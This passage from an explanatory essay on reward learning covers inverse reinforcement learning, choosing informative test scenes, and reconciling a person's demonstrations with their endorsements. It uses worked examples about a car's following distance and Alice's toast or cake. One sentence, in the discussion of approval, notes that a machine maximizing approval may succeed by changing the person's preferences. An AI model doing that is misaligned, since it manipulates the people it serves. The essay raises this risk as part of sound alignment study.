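The lost reward is what an owner who cares about the laptop loses if the arm avoids the left side instead. The last column gives the average information researchers gain from her choice between the two paths, if both rewards start out equally likely and β is 0.05. One bit would settle which reward is right. The best of these tests puts the laptop exactly where the arm would carry the mug under the wrong reward, because the owner is then least likely to choose the wrong path.

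*CRED* describes an automatic way to find such scenes. The program samples reward functions from its current belief, computes the best path for each, and varies the scene to find the pair of paths whose comparison would reveal the most. In simulations, another method that stayed in one scene and showed slight variations of the best path under its current estimate ran out of informative questions after about eight. A study that asks people to endorse a robot's best behavior in the scene where they taught it has the same limitation.

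Twenty-five people then taught assigned preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, by answering six questions with each method. In the tabletop task, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random trajectories in randomly changed scenes, and 0.51 with the single scene. CRED's advantage over random scenes was not statistically significant here, but it was in a delivery task (0.78 against 0.57). Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier to judge than the random ones. The study did not ask people to endorse the learned rewards, but the same search could choose scenes for checking a reward that a robot already has.

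A good test scene also has to involve something the person cares about. Trinh and colleagues had a simulated robot request its next demonstration in the situation with the greatest plausible loss, measured by a near-worst case among the rewards that were still possible. This reduced the share of situations it needed to see by about 13%. Researchers could choose test scenes by the same rule. Brown and colleagues tried a simpler rule, which selects situations where the best action is much better than the average action, but many of those situations tested the same thing.

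In principle, a small number of scenes could be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that, under certain assumptions about how people act, demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can resolve ambiguity about the reward that no amount of data from one environment could. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can use two specially constructed environments to verify approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and reward. But their tester knows the true reward, can build any environment, and can see everything the robot would do in it, none of which is true of a robot arm's owner.

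Researchers can also ask a demonstrator whether the robot is ready to work on its own, which is a more demanding question than whether she liked what she saw. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), people taught a robot until they thought it had learned their preferences and was ready to work on its own, and the researchers measured its regret. A person who calls a robot ready is predicting how it will behave in scenes she has not watched. Measuring regret can show whether her confidence was justified, but this again requires a known reward.

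These methods for choosing scenes can distinguish only between rewards that the robot or its designers have thought of. If the owner was protecting a stack of papers beside the laptop, a test that moves only the laptop would make "avoid the laptop" look wrong and "avoid the left side" look right. Letting her rearrange the table would help, because she is more likely than the designers to move the papers.

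## When demonstrations and endorsements conflict, which should a learner follow?

The hypothetical driver from earlier keeps a gap of 1.0 s when she drives but chooses 1.5 s when she is a passenger. Her car must keep some gap in traffic even if no one knows why her choices differ, so its engineers need a rule for setting the gap from conflicting evidence.

### The case for what people do

IRL shares with much of economics the assumption that people's choices reveal their preferences, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out. The assumption is appealing partly because people have to live with the consequences of what they do, but not always of what they say they prefer. A driver who keeps a 1.0 s gap accepts some danger and saves some time every day, whereas someone who ticks "I would prefer a longer gap" on a form never has to sit through the slower trip. The driver's ordinary commute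 also produces hours of evidence without a researcher whom she might want to please.

But the consequences she faces at the wheel come from having to drive the car herself. If she leaves a long gap, other cars cut in and she has to keep adjusting her speed, which an automated car would do for her. An endorsement can also have consequences. If she commutes for a week in each car and then keeps one of them for a year, she has to live with her choice. The argument about consequences therefore favors choices that have them over choices that don't, whether the person is acting or judging.

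Behavior alone also can't show which actions were mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner favoring simpler models of how people decide still can't rule out absurd explanations, such as that people act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. In principle, the driver could hate short gaps and systematically choose them anyway. Nobody would believe this, but the reasons for rejecting it come from outside the record of her driving, including what people say about their own choices.

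### The case for what people approve

An endorsement concerns what the machine should do, which is what the engineers have to decide. The woman is the one who will be riding, and when she picks the 1.5 s car from the passenger seat, the engineers don't have to work out how much of her own driving came from habit, effort or clumsiness.

However, her answer covers only the rides she compared and the question she thought she was answering. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, people who give judgments to reward learners usually rate how good something is of its kind, such as how well a robot achieved its goal, not what they want overall. A passenger may rate a gentle ride as a good ride and still want a faster one when she is late for a flight.

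Approval also changes with novelty, politeness and familiarity, and a machine that maximizes approval may succeed by changing the person's preferences. Demonstrations recorded before the person first used the machine have an advantage because the machine can't have influenced them.

### One reward behind both signals

Because Jeon and colleagues model every signal as a choice, their framework can also combine a demonstration with an endorsement, on the assumption that the same reward produced both. If the choices are independent once the reward is known, the learner can multiply their probabilities:

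P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, β₁) · … · P(cₙ | r, βₙ)

Here r is a candidate reward, c₁ is the first choice, and β₁ is the person's reliability when making that kind of choice. The woman's two choices show how much the result can depend on β.

As before, the weight on delay, a, is 1, the weight on danger, b, is equally likely to be 1 or 2.25, and the learner considers only gaps of 1.0 s and 1.5 s. It uses β = 4 for both her demonstration and her endorsement. She would choose 1.0 s with probability 66.1% if b = 1 and 26.9% if b = 2.25, so her demonstration of 1.0 s favors b = 1 by 2.46 to 1. She would choose 1.5 s with probability 33.9% if b = 1 and 73.1% if b = 2.25, so her endorsement of 1.5 s favors b = 2.25 by 2.16 to 1.

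| Evidence | Odds | Probability that b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| She demonstrates 1.0 s | 2.46 to 1 for b = 1 | 71% |
| She endorses 1.5 s | 2.16 to 1 for b = 2.25 | 32% |
| Both | 1.14 to 1 for b = 1 | 53% |
| Both, with β halved to 2 for the demonstration | 1.40 to 1 for b = 2.25 | 42% |

If the learner assumes that she is equally reliable when driving and when endorsing, the demonstration is slightly stronger evidence than the endorsement. If it assumes that she is half as reliable when driving, the demonstration's ratio falls to 1.54 to 1 and the endorsement is stronger. Her behavior is the same in both cases, so the result changes only because of the assumption about β.

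The gap that suits the more probable value of b isn't always the best choice, though. If b is 2.25, a 1.0 s gap is 0.25 worse for her than a 1.5 s gap. If b is 1, the 1.5 s gap is 0.17 worse. A car choosing between the two should therefore pick 1.0 s only if the probability that b = 1 is above 60%. In both of the last two rows of the table, it should keep 1.5 s.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β separately for each kind of feedback. They prove that when a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, which helps explain why overestimating it is so harmful. But a better estimate of β can't correct every kind of mistake. In their simulations of demonstrations, estimating β helped when the simulated person was shortsighted, but not when the person overestimated the chance of good outcomes. With a lower β, the learner would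 treat the woman's driving as noisy, but it still wouldn't learn that she consistently drives closer than she wants to be driven.

The learner can also go wrong by treating repeated demonstrations as independent. If it counts five mornings of driving at 1.0 s as five independent choices, it still assigns 98% probability to b = 1 after one endorsement of 1.5 s. The car would need six endorsements to switch to the longer gap. Yet the five mornings may all reflect a single habit. A car that records driving every day and asks for an opinion once a month will follow the demonstrations, even if its designers meant to treat both signals fairly.

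In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten simulated environments. Judgments about groups of similar situations and actions generally did best, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. All the feedback was generated from known rewards, so although it could be noisy, the different kinds always reflected the same aims. The experiments therefore do not show how a learner should handle a person who does one thing and endorses another.

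### When the driver and the passenger have different rewards

Suppose the woman's true b is 1 as a driver and 2.25 as a passenger. The learner assumes a single reward and records 100 choices from each role. On average, she will choose 1.0 s about 66 times as a driver and 27 times as a passenger, or 93 times in all. About 92 such choices would support the two hypotheses equally, so the pooled data provide almost no evidence for one over the other.

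The learner will probably be very confident anyway. Each choice that goes one way instead of the other multiplies the odds by more than five, so small chance variations in the total have large effects. Mostly by luck, the learner will end up more than 99% sure that b = 1 in about 40% of such records, and more than 99% sure that b = 2.25 in about 30%. It has mistaken a difference between two roles for noise within one, and this error doesn't average out over 200 choices as ordinary noise would.

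If the learner also considers values of b between 1 and 2.25, it will tend to settle near b = 1.6 and keep a gap of about 1.27 s. That gap suits her almost as well as her favorite, scoring only 0.04 worse. A compromise works here because the gaps between 1.0 s and 1.5 s are all tolerable. But someone who passes a pothole on the left when driving and prefers to pass it on the right when riding would not want the car to drive through it.

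### Keeping the conflict open

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) propose in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that a learner should become less certain when demonstrations and endorsements conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have asked for toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake. The learner can't tell which, but it can conclude that at least one of its assumptions about her is wrong. If it multiplied two confident and incompatible estimates, every reward would have a very low probability. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to one would then make the least improbable reward look like a confident answer.

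Their main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts with one reward inferred from each source. It simulates behavior under each reward and mixes the two behaviors in a random proportion, such as 30% toast and 70% cake. It then uses IRL to find a single reward that would explain the mixture, and repeats this with other proportions to get a range of rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that a machine optimizing any reward in this range will do at least as well, by the person's true reward, as one optimizing the worse of the two original rewards. This rules out a compromise worse than both, like driving through the pothole, but it guarantees little if both original rewards are badly wrong.

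The machine can then delay irreversible decisions. In a simulated kitchen, it can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or toast. If one reward favors cake and the other toast, it should make the dough, which is useful for both, and then wait. MIRD was among the methods least likely to let one reward overwhelm the other, though it occasionally did nothing. But pasta is made directly from flour, so if Alice wanted pasta, making the dough was a mistake. A more cautious version of MIRD also considers new combinations of the weights in the two rewards. It can leave the flour alone in case she wants pasta, but the machine will get less done if it has to account for every such possibility.

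Another of their examples shows why a learner should consider rewards between the two it started with. An assistant can book Alice a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6, or a one-hour flight for $9. She says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually preferred cheaper ones. If an hour matters to her nine times as much as a dollar, the one-hour flight is best, and if a dollar matters nine times as much as an hour, the nine-hour flight is best. But if an hour is worth $1 to her, the five-hour flight is best, and if it is worth $2, the two-hour flight is. An assistant that optimized either of the two original rewards would never book the five-hour or two-hour flight.

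Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask Alice before it books, but they did not test a learner that asks questions, and they ran all their experiments in the toy kitchen. If the assistant asks while her friends are still listening, Alice may say "toast" again, and the assistant will gain nothing. Questions also take time and attention, which may be worth more than the answers.

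The driving example shows when a question is worth asking. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 53% chance that b = 1 for the woman as a passenger, so it keeps a gap of 1.5 s. Because it may be wrong, its expected loss is 0.089 per ride. If she chooses between the two gaps once more, the expected loss falls to 0.062. If answering bothers her as much as two rides in a car that follows too closely, a loss of 0.5, the improvement will make up for the bother after 19 rides. The question is therefore worth asking in a car she uses every day, but not in a taxi.

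### Demonstrations first, questions second

A practical compromise is to start with the reward inferred from demonstrations and then let the person's choices overrule it. This works even if the person has different rewards as a driver and as a passenger, as long as the learner has some idea how the two are related. Käthner and Griesche's function for predicting preferred overtaking styles from manual driving is one example of such a relationship.

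Suppose that among earlier users who drove with b = 1, 70% also had b = 1 as passengers and 30% had b = 2.25. Then even an unlimited record of the woman's driving can make the learner only 70% sure that she has b = 1 as a passenger. That is above the 60% threshold, so the car starts with a 1.0 s gap. One endorsement of 1.5 s lowers the probability to 52%, and the car switches, no matter how many hours she has driven.

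Some evidence supports starting with demonstrations and then using comparisons. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful feedback at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons became more useful later. DemPref, which Palan and colleagues' participants preferred to IRL alone, also begins with a demonstration. But Ghosal and colleagues warn against making this a fixed rule. They found that if people are unreliable enough, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even when people are equally unreliable at both. A demonstrator chooses from every possible trajectory, many of which reveal little about the reward, while the learner can pick two informative ones for a comparison. It may be better to begin with comparisons for someone who can barely control a robot arm.

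*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) builds the compromise into a car's trajectory planner. The planner minimizes travel time plus a weighted sum of five sources of discomfort: accelerating, braking, sideways acceleration, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in both directions. A passenger repeatedly compares two driving styles, and the algorithm uses the answers to adjust the weights. The researchers had found that tuning more than three weights this way took an impractical number of rides, some of them uncomfortable.

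To save the passenger some of this work, they had a "virtual decision-maker" answer comparisons first. It always prefers the trajectory that better fits a statistical model of recorded human driving. The learner then estimates a utility g for each driving style, and models the probability that someone prefers style i to style j as

Φ((g(i) − g(j)) / (√2·σ))

Φ converts its input into a probability, and σ measures the noise in the answers. The learner assumes much more noise for the virtual decision-maker than for the passenger. If two styles differ by 1 in utility, the model gives a passenger with σ of 0.5 a 92% chance of picking the better one, and the virtual decision-maker, with σ of 2, only a 64% chance. The passenger's answer therefore has more influence when it conflicts with the virtual decision-maker's, much as an endorsement has more influence when the learner lowers β for demonstrations.

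The recorded driving came from 22 laps of a 2.4 km test track, in five styles. Theiner and colleagues built the virtual decision-maker from four of the styles and used the fifth to simulate a passenger. In the run they describe in most detail, the ordinary method needed about 60 rounds of comparison to match the new method's first-round result. The new method consistently did better across five trials of each method, and it mostly avoided proposing extreme driving.

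The passenger was simulated, however, and the prior did not come from its own driving. The simulated passenger also preferred whatever most resembled a recorded human style. The experiment therefore shows that driving data can speed up the search when a passenger wants to be driven the way somebody drives, but not how quickly the method would recover if a real passenger wanted something that none of the drivers did. Each comparison also covered two full laps, so 50 rounds would have taken a real passenger 240 km.

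### What would the person endorse on reflection?

Alice's actions and her words may both be poor guides to what she would want after thinking it over. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. If Alice feels the same way about cake, a robot that perfectly predicts her choices could still fail to help her, because bringing her cake would satisfy a desire she would rather not act on.

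In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), the economists Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian draw a similar distinction between the preferences that explain people's choices and "normative preferences", which represent their actual interests. They expect the two to differ more when choices are complex, when people have little experience, or when the good and bad effects of a choice come at different times. Somebody choosing a driving style on a first automated ride has little experience, so their endorsement, like their demonstration, may not reflect their actual interests.

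Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) proposes a way to judge what is better for people without guessing at hidden interests. In their approach, one option is clearly better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. An analyst can also leave out choices people made while misunderstanding the facts. If driving and riding count as two settings for the same choice, neither 1.0 s nor 1.5 s is clearly better for the woman, and the rule doesn't determine which to use. If driving and riding are different activities, she has made two consistent choices, and only her choice as a passenger is relevant to the car.

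In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that the search for people's true preferences treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that economists have given no good reason to believe in such an agent. Removing a person's mistakes may not leave a consistent set of preferences. The passenger might want a 1.5 s gap when she is watching the road and a 1.0 s gap when she is reading. Neither choice rests on a false belief or bad logic, so there may be no fact about which gap she "really" prefers.

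Reflection is still useful despite this objection. The woman can learn how well the car brakes, try both gaps and change her mind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that learners should give more weight to decisions people have considered for longer, which doesn't require assuming that people have a perfectly rational inner self. But the objection is a reason not to let a learner overrule what the woman says based on its prediction of what she would decide.

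The paper also argues that people may have no preference between two options without finding them equally good. Suppose a passenger can't choose between a faster trip and a calmer one. If they were equally good to her, taking a minute off the calmer trip should make her choose it. If she still can't choose, she may have no fixed rate for trading time against calm. A forced choice would record a preference anyway, and under the Boltzmann model, inconsistent answers would imply that the two trips have similar rewards.

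*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects preferences as the ultimate target for general-purpose assistants. It proposes that they follow standards suited to their role, as a good human assistant would, and treat preferences as information about how to help. But it accepts learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one aim off against another. Setting a car's following distance is probably such a task, but managing someone's diet is less likely to be one.

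### Habits, ignorance and other people

A driver who follows too closely may say she wishes she didn't. If the car copies her, it continues a habit she disowns, but she may disown it only because that sounds respectable. Engineers could test whether she will accept slower trips by letting her lock the car's gap at 1.5 s or more each Sunday for the coming week. If she keeps renewing the lock after experiencing those trips, she has good reason to prefer a car that doesn't drive like her. If she stops after one week, she may have learned that she didn't mean what she said, or she may have given in to impatience. The car could then ask her which it was, but it should not keep enforcing the longer gap after she stops renewing the lock.

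When people approve of behavior without knowing the relevant facts, their demonstrations can be the better guide. Suppose a man always washes the chopping board after cutting raw chicken. His kitchen robot only wipes it, but he doesn't see this and approves of the meal. His approval is good evidence about the taste and timing, but not about hygiene. The robot should therefore set its β for his approval close to zero for any feature he couldn't observe, and rely on his demonstrations for those features. Better still, it could tell him that it doesn't wash the board and ask again whether he approves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls alignment with better-informed preferences only a partial solution, because people can also adapt to oppressive or addictive conditions.

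Other people's safety is a different problem, because the user's demonstrations and endorsements may agree and still be a poor basis for the car's behavior. Suppose a woman drives at 1.0 s and also likes to be driven at 1.0 s, so that a = b = 1 in both roles. A short gap also endangers the people in the car ahead. If c is the weight on that danger, the total cost becomes

a·h + (b + c)/h

and the best gap is √((b + c)/a). With c = 1, it rises from 1.0 s to 1.41 s. More evidence about what she wants for herself can't supply the right value of c, because the people in the other car had no say in it.

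Jeon and colleagues note that adapting a machine to its users takes control away from its designers. They think this may be fine for a home robot but not for a safety-critical system like a car, where designers may have to impose some constraints in advance. Theiner and colleagues' planner treats safety and physical limits as constraints in this way and learns only the weights on comfort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that everyone with a stake in a system agree on the standards it must meet. If road users settled on a minimum of 1.2 s, the car could still give the first woman her 1.5 s, but the second would have to accept 1.2 s, regardless of how she drove or what she approved.
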